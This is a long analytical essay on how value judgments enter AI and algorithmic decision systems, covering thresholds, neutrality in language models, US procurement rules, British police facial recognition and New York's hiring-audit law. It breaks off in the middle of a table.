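Philosophers have long argued about whether science can be free of values. In *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, Rudner (1953) argued that values enter scientific reasoning itself. This is a stronger argument than pointing out that values affect which problems scientists study, since that choice arguably comes before the science starts. Scientists have to accept or reject hypotheses, but evidence never proves a hypothesis completely. They must therefore decide when the evidence is strong enough, and that depends on how bad a mistake would be. Accepting that a drug contains no lethal dose of a toxic ingredient takes stronger evidence than accepting that a batch of belt buckles is sound. Rudner's reasoning is now called the argument from inductive risk.

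For a decision threshold, the argument can be put in numbers. Let p be the probability that someone has a condition, m the harm of missing it and a the harm of a false alarm. The average harm is p × m without a flag and (1 − p) × a with one, so flagging does less harm when:

p > a / (a + m)

If a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold for flagging a case should be a risk of 1/(1 + 9), or 10%, the figure in the ADNEX study of ovarian tumours. A threshold of 50%, a common default in software, implies that the two errors are equally bad, even if nobody considered the question. Setting a fixed budget also requires a judgment. Rotterdam could investigate only about 1,000 welfare recipients a year, but somebody decided how much to spend on investigations.

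Douglas extends the argument to the classification of data in *Rejecting the Ideal of Value-Free Science*. In a study completed in 1978, researchers exposed rats to one of three doses of the pollutant dioxin, or to none, and after two years examined slides of their livers for tumours. Over the next 14 years, three groups re-examined the slides and reached different conclusions about the cancer rates. A re-examination sponsored by industry was later used to weaken water standards in Maine. Because too many false positives would lead to needless regulation and too many false negatives to weak protection, anyone classifying a doubtful slide has to consider which error is worse.

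People who label training data also choose which mistake to risk. Amsterdam's investigators did this when they marked doubtful welfare applications "investigation worthy", and the city's model learned from their decisions. Changing the model's threshold later would not have corrected the labels.

Douglas argues that values can help scientists decide how much evidence to demand, but can't take the place of evidence.

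### Whether a system can just report probabilities

Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, replied that scientists should report the probability of a hypothesis instead of accepting or rejecting it. A batch of polio vaccine might be safe enough for a vet to give to a monkey but not for a doctor to give to a child. No single verdict on the batch suits both, but the vet and the doctor can use the same probability and weigh the possible mistakes differently.

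Rudner had anticipated this reply. He argued that a scientist who reports a probability of 90% has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 90%, and so has made the same kind of decision. Jeffrey answered that scientists shouldn't accept hypotheses about probabilities either, but conceded that Rudner's objection was one of the most serious difficulties for his view. Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, agrees with critics that Rudner's argument has faults but defends its conclusion for scientists who advise policy makers.

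For AI systems, the regress is probably less of a problem than the quality of the data. Developers can check a model's calibration, but only against recorded outcomes, which may be wrong. Douglas gives the example of epidemiologists who rely on death certificates, which are unreliable for some rare cancers, though nobody knows well how unreliable. Arrest records have a similar weakness.

Some deployed systems can follow Jeffrey's advice, as ADNEX does by leaving the threshold to clinicians. The bank's software can't, because the payment has to succeed or fail while the customer waits, and a passport gate has to open or stay shut. Whoever sets the threshold for such a system makes the judgment that Jeffrey wanted to leave to the user. Even developers who supply only probabilities have to choose what to predict, and the American health software predicted cost instead of illness.

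Jeffrey's reply therefore works for a developer who sells forecasts, but not for a whole system that acts on them. However, almost everyone agrees on some value judgments, such as that a lethal drug is worse than a faulty buckle. Inductive risk rules out neutrality on contested values only where people disagree about how bad the errors are, as they do about detaining defendants who might not have reoffended.

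### The authority of impersonal numbers

A score can look free of judgment because nobody makes a judgment while the system runs. Douglas calls this procedural objectivity, meaning that the result is the same whoever carries out the procedure. Marking a multiple-choice exam is an example, though somebody still had to choose the questions.

In *Trust in Numbers* (1995), the historian Theodore Porter argued that officials adopt strict numerical rules mainly when outsiders distrust them. The US Army Corps of Engineers, for example, tightened its rules for comparing the costs and benefits of dams while railways, power companies and rival agencies attacked its projects. Porter described quantification as "a way of making decisions without seeming to decide".

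Lorraine Daston and Peter Galison, in *Objectivity* (2007), traced a related ideal, that of removing the observer, through the pictures in scientific atlases. The physicist Arthur Worthington spent years drawing splashes of liquid as symmetrical, until photographs in the 1890s showed that they were not. Many scientists of the period came to trust an untouched photograph, with all its flaws, over a tidied drawing. Daston and Galison argue that this was one of several historical ideals of good science, and that in the twentieth century scientists again relied on trained judgment to interpret images.

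In *Situated Knowledges* (1988), Donna Haraway rejected the idea of a view from nowhere, calling it a "god trick". Haraway argued that every observer has a particular standpoint, and that knowledge is more objective when people acknowledge theirs and take responsibility for it. Haraway also rejected the relativist claim that all standpoints are equally good. The criticism of the view from nowhere applies to a skin-disease model tested mostly on pale skin, because its score describes accuracy for some patients but looks like a fact about skin in general.

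These arguments help explain why people might trust a score too much, but they don't show that any particular score is wrong. Impersonal rules also protect people from officials' favouritism and grudges, which is a good reason for distrustful outsiders to demand them.

### Whether tools can have politics

Langdon Winner's essay *Do Artifacts Have Politics?* (1980) argues that a design can itself favour some people over others. Its best-known example is the low bridges that the planner Robert Moses built over parkways on Long Island, supposedly to stop buses from bringing poor and Black New Yorkers to the beaches. Later scholars disputed the story, partly because the parkways were closed to buses anyway.

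Another of Winner's examples, the mechanical tomato harvester, doesn't depend on a hidden motive, because he didn't think anyone had plotted its effects. Researchers at the University of California developed the machine, which was too expensive for small farms. The number of tomato growers in California fell from about 4,000 in the early 1960s to about 600 in 1973, and by the late 1970s an estimated 32,000 jobs had disappeared.

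Joseph Pitt defended the opposite view, that only people have values, in a 2014 essay whose title begins "Guns Don't Kill, People Kill". On this view, someone who inspects one of Moses's bridges will find building materials but no values. Many people with different aims also contribute to any large design, so it is unclear whose values it would contain. This position has the advantage of keeping responsibility with people, who might otherwise blame the tool.

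Pitt's argument about responsibility is convincing, but it doesn't show that users bear all of it. A detective who treats a face match as proof is responsible for the arrest that follows. But a nurse who receives a list of high-risk patients usually can't see or change the fact that the software ranked them by cost. The people who chose cost as the label are responsible for that choice, and Winner and Pitt could agree on this. They would still disagree, mainly about whether to call the resulting advantage a property of the tool. A hospital deciding whether to buy the software needs to know that the advantage exists, and Pitt's argument gives no reason to doubt that it does.

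### One rule for everyone

In *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (2018), Jon Kleinberg, Jens Ludwig, Sendhil Mullainathan and Cass Sunstein defend algorithms without claiming they are neutral. Managers who reject a job applicant can offer a plausible reason, and may not know the real one. The developers of a hiring model have to specify the outcome it predicts, the inputs it uses and the examples it learns from. If the law makes them keep records of these choices, investigators can examine each one and run the model again with one detail changed. Discrimination should then be easier to prove than when a person makes the decision.

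The audit of the American health software supports this argument, because researchers traced most of the racial gap to a single label. The argument applies less well to chatbots. A manager who asks a chatbot to shortlist applicants does not specify a measurable outcome, so there is no label to inspect, though investigators can still change the applicants' names and compare its answers.

A different defence is that equal treatment requires a system to ignore group membership. Two people with the same record have the same claim to a loan, and neither should do worse because of how other members of a group behave. The bank's higher limit for customers born abroad deliberately breaks this rule. A group-blind system also spares officials from sorting people by race. An outsider can check that it doesn't use race directly by reading its list of inputs.

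At the same COMPAS score, women reoffended less often than men, so a court that ignored sex and used one threshold could detain women who posed less risk than some men it released. People who defend ignoring sex can answer that a woman and a man with the same record deserve the same decision anyway. But whether courts should go by people's records or by the best estimate of their risk is a contested question of values, and choosing a rule that ignores sex means taking a side on it.

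Even if a system should make decisions without knowing which demographic group each person belongs to, its testers need that information to measure whether its results are unequal across groups.

### Approximating political neutrality

Language models answer questions about abortion, taxes and elections, where the disagreement is often entirely about values. In *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible*, Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025) define political neutrality as not favouring some political viewpoints over others, and argue that no model can fully achieve it. They reason that a moderate answer is itself a political position, that silence tends to favour the stronger side, and that neutrality rests on values such as tolerance, which not everyone shares. Models also learn from biased text and biased human ratings, and their answers vary from one run to the next.

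Fisher and colleagues add that nobody can confirm that a model is neutral, because its effects are uncertain and its developers' intentions are hidden. This shows only that neutrality would be hard to verify. They also accept that limited neutrality may be possible among people who agree on values such as tolerance. Following the philosopher Joseph Raz, they treat neutrality as a matter of degree and describe eight ways to approximate it.

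| Approach | What it involves | A drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | The model declines to answer | It may withhold useful facts, such as a minority's legal rights |
| Avoidance | The model gives related facts but no direct answer | Stating current school spending may seem to endorse it |
| Reasonable pluralism | The model presents all reasonable views | Someone has to decide which views are reasonable |
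| Output transparency | A label warns that an answer is biased | The answer can still influence the reader |
| Uniform neutrality | All users get the same treatment, and so do similar topics | The model can't tailor answers to a user's needs |
| Reflective neutrality | The model mirrors each user's views | It may reinforce the user's biases |
| System transparency | Developers publish the model's known biases | The biases remain |
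| Neutrality through diversity | Users choose among models with different biases | Contradictory answers may confuse them |

Developers can't adopt all eight, because a model that gives everyone the same answer can't also mirror each user's views.

Fisher and colleagues tested four leading models of the time, all since replaced. When asked for political opinions, GPT-4o presented several reasonable views in 99.3% of its answers, while DeepSeek's R1 took a side without acknowledging it in about 21%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave several views in 68.8% of its answers about rights in the UN's Universal Declaration of Human Rights, where the researchers wanted a direct answer. GPT-4o classified the answers, including its own, and a check by two people on a small sample found only 75% agreement, so small differences between models mean little.

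The human rights result shows why balance isn't always neutral. A model that presented freedom from slavery as one view among several would imply that the matter was still open. Douglas similarly says that taking a middle position is reasonable in an unsettled debate but not when one end of the range is racist.

### The US order on ideological neutrality

In July 2025 President Donald Trump made neutrality a condition of federal purchases of language models. The White House's *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025) orders agencies to buy only models that follow two principles. "Truth-seeking" requires answers to be accurate and to acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete. "Ideological neutrality" requires that models not "manipulate responses in favor of ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). Developers may not intentionally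 build partisan judgments into a model's answers unless users ask for them or can readily find out about them.

One of the order's examples is a model that changed the race or sex of popes, Vikings and America's founders in pictures, a factual error that people of any politics can recognise. But the order also lists unconscious bias and systemic racism among the concepts that make up DEI, although researchers test claims about both. The order takes a side on contested values because it names only DEI as a dogma. The government can reply that any buyer may specify what it wants, but having that right does not make its choice neutral.

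The order is less strict than its language suggests, because vendors can disclose ideological judgments instead of removing them, for example by publishing the standing instructions they give a model. Such disclosure resembles Fisher and colleagues' concept of system transparency.

The Office of Management and Budget (OMB) told agencies in December 2025 how to apply the order. Its guidance, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), repeats the neutrality principle but omits the words "such as DEI". Agencies must ask vendors for at least a policy on acceptable use, a summary of the model or its data, guidance for users and a way to report answers that break the principles. They may also ask for the results of bias tests. Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their procedures, and the instructions expire after two years unless OMB extends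 them. Hickok (2026) criticised OMB for letting vendors evaluate themselves and for weak scrutiny of existing contracts.

The General Services Administration (GSA), which arranges purchasing for much of the government, struggled to turn the principles into a contract clause. Its first draft named DEI as a prohibited dogma. The law firm Baker Botts objected that the draft gave no standard for telling ideological content from a legitimate safety measure. According to the law firm Venable (2026), the June 2026 draft dropped the reference to DEI but still barred contractors from embedding "partisan or ideological judgments" through training data, system prompts or other means. Palantir, Microsoft, Nvidia and other companies still objected, as Will reported in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (2026).

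GSA removed that ban from the final clause, which is effective from 19 October 2026. Will (2026) explains in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* that contractors must now use "reasonable efforts" to make models prioritise accuracy and objectivity. The government can still test models for "unsolicited ideological content" and suspend their use at any time. The law firm Wiley notes in *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* that formal rulemaking will follow.

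Critics of the drafts were relieved but not satisfied. *‘Hallelujah’: Stakeholders react with praise and concern to GSA AI acquisitions clause* (Will, 2026) quotes Jessica Tillipman, a procurement law specialist, as saying the changes reflected how unworkable the requirement was. Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, worried that officials could label content they disliked "ideological" and refuse to work with its supplier. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology thought the shorter clause reduced the room for such political pressure but did not eliminate it.

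The order remains in force. On 20 October the Pentagon issued contract templates for applying both principles and told buyers that compliance was mandatory, though they could adapt the wording to each purchase, as Harper reported in *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (2026).

OMB's instructions do not specify how to measure neutrality. One test they suggest uses pairs of prompts on political topics, such as the same question about two politicians from rival parties. Someone has to decide which pairs are comparable. If one politician has broken far more promises than the other, a model that praised both equally would pass a test of even treatment but fail the order's accuracy requirement.

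## What internal documents show about the interests behind technical choices

Whoever picks the pairs of politicians for a neutrality test can affect its result, and every AI system depends on many choices of this kind. Testing the finished system can show which groups its errors affect, but not who chose the setting that produced those errors, what they knew about its effects or what they gained from it. Minutes, contracts and court records sometimes contain that information.

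Journalists and campaigners usually see only the internal documents that somebody leaked or a public body agreed to release, and officials write minutes knowing that others may read them. A document is most convincing when it embarrasses the organisation that wrote it, or when that organisation is given the chance to dispute it and doesn't.

### The British police threshold

Every British police force that searches faces in the Police National Database uses the same threshold. In *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, Wilding and Boffey describe police chiefs' documents that record why the chiefs raised the threshold and then lowered it. The Home Office's published reply to the journalists did not deny their account.

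The Home Office supplies the search system that police forces use. After the department updated the algorithm in 2021, its own tests found a seven-fold increase in correct matches. They also found more false positives for women than for men, and differences between racial groups, so officials had some evidence of unequal errors by 2022. In October 2023 Chris Philp, then the policing minister, asked forces to double their searches by the following May.

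According to the Home Office, the department commissioned the National Physical Laboratory's test that winter, alongside work to "significantly increase" searching. Sarah Jones, a later policing minister, gave another reason for the test in *Police: Biometrics* (Jones, 2025), a written answer to Parliament. The test would help police forces check that they were meeting their legal duty to consider equality.

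People received the results at very different times. The dates for officials and ministers come from a second written answer, *Police: Biometrics* (Jones, 2026).

| Date | Who learned of the results |
|---|---|
| March 2024 | Home Office officials, from draft findings |
| September 2024 | Police chiefs |
| October 2024 | Home Office ministers |
| Late November 2025 | The data protection regulator |
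| 4 December 2025 | The public |

In September 2024 police chiefs learned that the software was more likely to suggest the wrong people when a picture showed a woman, a Black person or someone aged 40 or under. The National Police Chiefs' Council, which coordinates the forces, ordered a higher threshold, and the share of searches that returned a possible match fell from 56% to 14%.

The council recorded that the change greatly reduced the effect of bias by race, age and gender, but "had a significant negative impact on operational effectiveness". Forces complained that a tactic that used to work now gave results "of limited benefit". The council reversed the change the following month.

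The laboratory delivered its final report in April 2025, and the Home Office published it that December. In an accompanying summary, the department wrote that "in a limited set of circumstances" the algorithm was more likely to wrongly include some demographic groups. The full report, published the same day, gave figures for each group, so the department did not hide the gaps. But the summary gave no threshold and did not mention that police had tried a stricter one and abandoned it. It said that police had acted on the findings by reissuing training and guidance. The word "limited" is also hard to defend, because the groups with higher false positive rates were women, Black and Asian people, and people under 42, who together make up most of the population.

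In its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), the ICO, the data regulator, called it "disappointing" that nobody had told it about the failures earlier, despite its regular contact with the Home Office and police. The Association of Police and Crime Commissioners (APCC) complained that the failures had been known for some time but not shared with the affected communities.

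### The case for the lower threshold

The police had a serious reason to want more results. The Home Office says in *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026) that facial recognition helps catch thousands of dangerous criminals every year. Police also use it to find missing people and identify the dead. A missed match can leave a violent offender free, and victims of crime come from every demographic group.

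An operator can also reject a wrong face on a list, but never sees the right face if the software left it out. The Home Office says a trained operator and an investigating officer look at every possible match and must find other evidence before acting. If a false match really takes up only a few minutes of an operator's time, the argument from inductive risk favours a low threshold.

This defence depends on the checks working, but police inspectors later found that some investigators had treated search results as evidence. The figure of thousands of criminals doesn't settle the matter either, because it covers facial recognition in general, while the 2024 dispute was about the extra arrests that a lower threshold made possible. The council's documents, as the journalists quote them, do not include the number of extra arrests.

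Pete Fussey, a former independent reviewer of the London police's use of facial recognition, asked whether the technology "only becomes useful if users accept racial and gender biases". The answer depends on how many of the lost results were useful.

### What the fall from 56% to 14% shows

A higher threshold removes both false and true leads. The two percentages alone aren't enough to work out how many of each it removes. For example, suppose police run 1,000 searches at each threshold, and the higher one removes every false match.

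| Number of searches | If 150 are for people in the database | If 400 are for people in the database |
|---|---|---|
| Lower threshold, right person returned | 150 | 350 |
| Lower threshold, only wrong people returned | 410 | 210 |
| Higher threshold, right person returned | 140 | 140 |
| Higher threshold, only wrong people returned | 0 | 0 |

In both columns, 560 searches return a result at the lower threshold and 140 at the higher one. With the higher threshold, police in the first column lose 10 true leads and avoid 410 false ones. In the second column they lose 210 true leads and avoid the same number of false ones, and many people would consider that too many true leads to lose.

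The National Physical Laboratory's figures point towards the first column. Even at a threshold of 0.9, the strictest for which it published results, the software returned the right person in about 92% of searches for someone in the database. If police pictures were as good as the laboratory's, and the higher threshold was no stricter than 0.9, at most about 15% of police searches were for someone in the database, because a larger share would have produced a match in more than 14% of searches. In that case, at least 41 of every 56 searches with a result at the lower threshold must have returned only wrong people.

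Police can reply that their pictures are much worse, and that a strict threshold may remove many true matches it would keep in a laboratory because a blurred CCTV image lowers the score for the right person. This is reasonable, but it also undermines the Home Office's claim that the software finds the right person in over 99% of searches, which comes from the same good photographs. If those photographs are a fair guide to police work, most of the lost results were false; otherwise, nobody knows how often the software finds the right person in police searches.

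Police could have measured how many correct identifications the stricter threshold lost. They had years of searches from solved cases, in which investigators had confirmed who was in the picture, and could have rerun them at both thresholds with a few days of computing. The result would have been much more useful than complaints about the number of leads.

The share of searches that returned a possible match later rose to 74% in the year to March 2026, well above its old level. Police may have lowered the threshold further, but a larger database or better pictures could also explain the rise.

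Another reason police chiefs faced such a hard choice was that the database still ran an outdated version of Cognitec's software. The company told Biometric Update that its later upgrades had significantly reduced bias. Cognitec has a commercial interest in making that claim, but the laboratory's results for Idemia's newer algorithm make it plausible.

### Contracts, trade secrets and payments

Police forces were at least trying to catch criminals. Other records show commercial interests at work, and they vary in how much they prove.

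The Federal Trade Commission's complaint accusing Rite Aid of misusing face recognition cited a contract in which one supplier gave no warranty that its face matching was accurate or reliable. Software contracts often contain such terms, so this doesn't prove that the supplier knew of a fault, but it does show how the consequences of errors can pass from one party to the next. The supplier was paid whether or not the matches were right, Rite Aid did not test them, and staff wrongly followed or searched shoppers who had not signed any agreement.

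Trade secrecy can stop people from finding out why a system produced a result. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), Eric Loomis, whose sentencing judge had seen his COMPAS risk score, argued that he couldn't challenge the score properly because its developer, Northpointe, kept the weighting of the factors secret. The Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld the sentence, partly because the judge had other grounds for it. But it ordered that judges who receive COMPAS scores must also receive written warnings. These must state, among other things, that the company has invoked trade secrecy to avoid disclosing how it calculates the scores, that nobody had yet validated the program on Wisconsin's population, and that some studies had questioned whether it classified too many minority offenders as high risk.

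The court acknowledged that the tool was being used on a new population without testing and might make unequal errors, but it left judges to allow for both problems without any figures. Northpointe had an ordinary reason for secrecy, since a competitor could copy a published formula. ProPublica could still compare scores with later arrests, but an outsider who finds a gap this way can't trace it to a particular question or weight. In *State v. Arteaga* (2023), a New Jersey appeals court took a stricter view of a face recognition search and ordered prosecutors to give the defendant details of the software, including its error rates.

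The clearest record of a payment concerns Practice Fusion, which sold an electronic health record system. The system used simple rules, not machine learning, to show doctors alerts about treatment. In a 2020 agreement with US prosecutors, the company admitted that it had asked an opioid manufacturer for nearly $1 million to create an alert about pain. Prosecutors said that drug companies had helped choose the guidelines behind such alerts and the criteria for when doctors saw them. Doctors had no way of knowing this, so the pain alert looked to them like impartial medical advice.

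The Practice Fusion case is better evidence of motive than any test could be. A researcher who found that the alert appeared too often might have blamed a badly chosen threshold, but the company's admission rules out an innocent mistake. However, prosecutors pursue the worst cases, so this one can't show how common such payments are.

Records can also show that an organisation was confident without good reason. Essex Police wrote in an equality assessment that it had "carefully considered issues regarding bias and algorithmic injustice" in its live face scanning. Big Brother Watch obtained the document under freedom of information law and disputed the claim, and Computer Weekly's *Essex Police discloses ‘incoherent’ facial recognition assessment* describes inconsistencies and poor methodology. The ICO reported that the force later paused live scanning, which suggests that the assessment was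 inadequate, though the people who wrote it may well have believed it.

### What researchers say they value

Many of the choices that shape a product come earlier, when researchers decide which problems are worth solving and what counts as success. Researchers explain their reasons in published papers, so studying these choices doesn't require leaked documents.

*The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research* (Birhane, Kalluri and colleagues, 2022) examined 100 highly cited papers from two leading conferences, ICML and NeurIPS, half from 2008 and 2009 and half from 2018 and 2019. The researchers went through the papers' main claims sentence by sentence, marked each quality that a paper presented as a merit, such as speed or simplicity, and ended up with 59 such values. They also recorded how each paper justified its project, whether it discussed possible harms, and who had employed or funded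 its authors.

Performance was the most common value, in 96% of the papers. Generalization, efficiency, quantitative evidence, novelty and building on past work were also very common. Only 15% of the papers explained how the project met a need in society, and 1% discussed a possible negative effect. The share of papers with at least one author from a company rose from 24% in the earlier period to 55% in the later one.

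When machine-learning researchers emphasize generalization, they usually mean that a model does well on held-back examples or on several standard benchmarks. These results don't guarantee that it will be accurate for new people, such as patients at a new hospital.

The counts are informative, but deciding which value a sentence expresses takes judgment. Someone who proves a theorem about an algorithm may have no particular use in mind, and researchers who don't mention harms may still care about them. Birhane and colleagues also argue that researchers define these values in ways that tend to concentrate power, for example by favouring methods that need huge datasets and computers. That is an interpretation of the texts, and the percentages alone don't establish it. They also don't show that company money changed anyone's values.

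The sample also ends just before NeurIPS began asking authors to discuss the wider effects of their work in 2020. Repeating the analysis with recent papers would almost certainly find that more than 1% mention harm, but a paragraph required by a conference is weaker evidence of what authors care about.

In *Do Datasets Have Politics?*, Scheuerman, Hanna and Denton (2021) had reached similar conclusions from a different kind of document, publications describing 114 computer vision datasets. They concluded that the datasets' creators tended to value efficiency over care, and universal coverage over attention to context. Their study used different categories, so it supports the general pattern but does not replicate the percentages.

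### Four questions about a neutral system

When a vendor or official calls a system neutral, these cases suggest asking who chose the target, who set the threshold, who is harmed by each kind of error, and who is allowed to see the results.

The vendor often chooses what a system predicts, as with the health software that predicted cost instead of illness, but someone else may set the threshold. In a third written answer, *Police: Biometrics* (Jones, 2026), the policing minister said that a chief constable sets the threshold for the national database on behalf of all forces. The Home Office issues no guidance on it. The person who weighs false matches against missed ones therefore comes from the police, who benefit from more leads. That is a good reason to have someone else check the decision, though it doesn't make the decision wrong.

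False matches harm people whose photographs are in the database. A review found that police were illegally keeping hundreds of thousands of custody images there, and a former biometrics commissioner put the number at probably several million, as Computer Weekly reports. Missed matches harm victims of crime. Neither group took part in the 2024 decision, though police can fairly claim to have spoken for the victims.

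The Home Office and the police chiefs refused to tell Wilding and Boffey which threshold was in use. It is hard to see how a burglar caught on a doorbell camera could use the number, though they might argue that secrecy keeps criminals from exploiting the setting. According to Computer Weekly, the laboratory publicly named 0.6 as a setting at which two forces could achieve equitable results with another product, NEC's live scanning software, so anyone can ask those forces whether they use it.

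### Ignorance, concealment and open trade-offs

An unequal result can come from people who did not know about it, people who knew and hid it, or people who knew and defended it in public. The manufacturer of the health software seems not to have known about the racial disparity, which it confirmed after outside researchers found it. Practice Fusion concealed the payment behind its alert. The researchers who tested the ADNEX model for ovarian tumours made their trade-off openly, by publishing how many unnecessary operations each threshold allows for each necessary one.

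The police decision doesn't fit any of these neatly. The chiefs wrote down both the reduction in bias and the loss of leads, so they made the trade-off knowingly, and it was defensible if most of the lost leads were true. But for more than a year, neither the regulator nor the public could challenge it. The records quoted so far do not show whether anyone meant to keep it from them or saw no duty to tell them. Better testing would not have solved the problem, since the test had worked, but publishing the threshold and the reasons for it would have helped.

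The replacement algorithm raises the same choice, because it shows no significant bias at some settings but still shows some at others. In March 2026 Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights asked the Home Secretary whether police would have to use the fair settings, and how many people they had arrested after a mistaken match. Jones gave the answer about chief constables six days later, in reply to a different question. In it, Jones described the threshold as a balance between fairness and the "operational imperative" to find true matches, which leaves police free to choose the same balance as in 2024.

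## What legal duties to test by group have produced

British police are free to choose that balance because the law behind their tests sets no limit on inequality. The public sector equality duty in the Equality Act 2010 only requires public bodies to have "due regard" to the need to eliminate discrimination. Other laws require employers to publish audits, require developers to use suitable data, or let people sue over unequal results. Some of these duties have produced useful measurements, but there is much less evidence that they have made error rates more equal.

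### Bridges and the duty to check

South Wales Police scanned the face of Ed Bridges, a Cardiff resident, in December 2017 and again at a protest in March 2018. The force was trying out a system that compares faces from surveillance cameras with those on a watchlist (Etherton, Sharp and Singh, 2020, *R (Bridges) -v- CC South Wales & ors*). Bridges lost in a lower court in 2019 but won in the Court of Appeal in 2020. According to the Law Gazette, the judges found that the force had breached the equality duty on both occasions and was still breaching it.

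The court found that police had breached their duty because they had "never sought to satisfy themselves" that the software had no unacceptable bias by race or sex, as quoted in PILA's *England and Wales Court of Appeal finds use of facial recognition technology* (2020). The court did not find that the software was biased, and Professional Security reports that the judges had no clear evidence either way. The manufacturer had kept details of its training data confidential, but according to Goulding's summary in *Bridges v South Wales Police* (2021), the court held that a public authority can't meet the duty by pleading a lack of information.

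An officer from the force had reviewed the system's alerts and seen no sign of bias. But he didn't know the race or sex of the people it had scanned without raising an alert, because the system deleted their data almost at once. Without that information, nobody could calculate a false positive rate for any group. The force also pointed out that an officer checked every match. The judges replied that people make mistakes too, and inspectors later found such mistakes in retrospective searches.

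Maxwell and Tomlinson (2020), in *Proving algorithmic discrimination*, ask whether the government or the person affected should have to test a government algorithm. The court in *Bridges* put that burden on the government, which is sensible because Bridges himself had no way to run the software on thousands of faces.

Police kept using face recognition, but they began testing it. The London and South Wales forces commissioned the National Physical Laboratory's 2023 study of NEC's software, and a minister later cited the equality duty as a reason for the test that found the gaps in Cognitec's. The duty therefore probably helped produce the best evidence on British police software. But it did not determine what police should do with that evidence, because a public body can comply by seriously considering a gap and then accepting it.

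### The Thompson case and the planned British law

In February 2024, cameras near London Bridge matched Shaun Thompson, a Black community worker, to a picture of his brother, who was on a police watchlist. Officers questioned Thompson and threatened to arrest him when he declined to give fingerprints. He and Silkie Carlo, the director of Big Brother Watch, took the Metropolitan Police to court. The High Court ruled against them in April 2026 in *The King (Shaun Thompson and Silkie Carlo) v The Commissioner of Police*.

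The claimants argued that the force's policy breached their rights to privacy, expression and assembly because it left officers too free to decide where to use the cameras and whom to look for. The judges disagreed, because the policy limited the cameras to three kinds of use and required senior officers to authorise each one. The policy dated from September 2024, seven months after police stopped Thompson.

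The claimants did not rely on the equality duty, and the judges described the risk of race discrimination as "no more than faintly asserted" (quoted in Biometric Update's *London police win legal challenge against live facial recognition deployment*). The ruling is therefore not evidence that the software has equal error rates. Page (2026), in *The legality of police live facial recognition policy*, also thinks the narrow challenge left significant questions open. On the day of the judgment, Starkey (2026) reported in *High Court challenge to Met Police's controversial use of facial recognition* that an appeal was expected.

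The government plans to go further than *Bridges* requires. On 4 November 2026 the Home Office announced that police technologies would need rigorous, independent tests for bias by age, gender and race. A new watchdog could seek an injunction to stop a force that broke the rules from using the technology. The Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics, facial recognition* (2026) extends the plan to other public bodies.

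None of the plan is law yet. William Webster, the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, welcomed it but found it lacked detail. In his *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026), he asks who will decide whether a particular use is acceptable, and which safeguards will be in the Police Reform Bill rather than a code of practice.

The announcement also sets no maximum error gap. It calls the replacement algorithm for retrospective searches "without bias", but that was true only at some thresholds. Unless the new law covers the threshold that police use, a force could pass the test at one threshold and run searches at another.

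### New York's audit law

Under New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021*, which took effect in July 2023, employers may not screen candidates with certain automated tools unless an independent auditor has examined the tool within the past year. Employers must also post a summary of the audit online and tell candidates about the tool.

Auditors calculate an impact ratio, which is a group's selection rate divided by the rate for the most selected group. In one of the city's examples, a tool selects 170 of 390 Black applicants (44%) and 412 of 797 White applicants (52%), so the ratio for Black applicants is 0.84. American regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination, a rule of thumb called the four-fifths rule.

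The audit law sets no minimum ratio. In another of the city's examples, software that scores applicants for "culture fit" puts 75% of Hispanic men and 25% of Asian women above the median, a ratio of 0.33. The employer could satisfy the audit law by publishing that ratio, though other discrimination laws would still apply.

Few employers published audits or notices to candidates. For *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024), 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers in late 2023, spending up to half an hour on each, and found 18 audits and 13 notices. The other employers did not necessarily break the law, because it covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Employers judge for themselves whether their use meets any of these conditions. Of 26 that answered the researchers'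 questions, 23 said the law did not apply to them.

An employer also has reasons not to publish. A low ratio could help someone sue, while the fine for not publishing is at most $500 for a first violation and $1,500 for each later one, though each day of use counts as a separate violation. *Auditing Work* (2024) reports that, according to auditors, some clients paid for an audit and then declined to post it. Only nine of the 386 ratios that Wright and colleagues collected were below 0.8, but employers with worse results may have kept them private.

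In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) report results from a larger collection that look less reassuring. Of all 116 audits they could find up to November 2024, 53% had at least one ratio below 0.8. The two findings can be reconciled, because an audit can contain more than twenty ratios and needs only one below 0.8 to count toward the 53%. Some of the groups compared are also small enough for chance to produce a low ratio.

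New York State's Comptroller reviewed the city's enforcement of its AI hiring law up to June 2025 and called it ineffective, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). City officials had examined 32 companies' audits and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff examined the same audits and found at least 17 possible problems. When the staff phoned the city's helpline with test complaints about hiring tools, 75% of the calls never reached the right department. The city has agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations, including better handling of complaints.

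Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) reports that the law led some employers to stop using the tools, even though nobody was enforcing it. One employer told Wright and colleagues that it still used them, but not for jobs in New York. Whether applicants there gained depends on how fairly recruiters now judge their applications, which the law doesn't require anyone to audit.

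### How an audit can miss an employer's own applicants

Vendors often sell one tool to many employers, and the city lets those employers share an audit based on pooled data. An employer that already uses the tool must contribute its own records, but the rules set no minimum share. An employer that has never used the tool need not contribute any. Suppose ten employers pool their data:

| | Black applicants selected | White applicants selected | Impact ratio |
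|---|---|---|---|
| Nine employers | 450 of 900 | 450 of 900 | 1.00 |
| The tenth employer | 20 of 100 | 50 of 100 | 0.40 |
| All ten | 470 of 1,000 | 500 of 1,000 | 0.94 |

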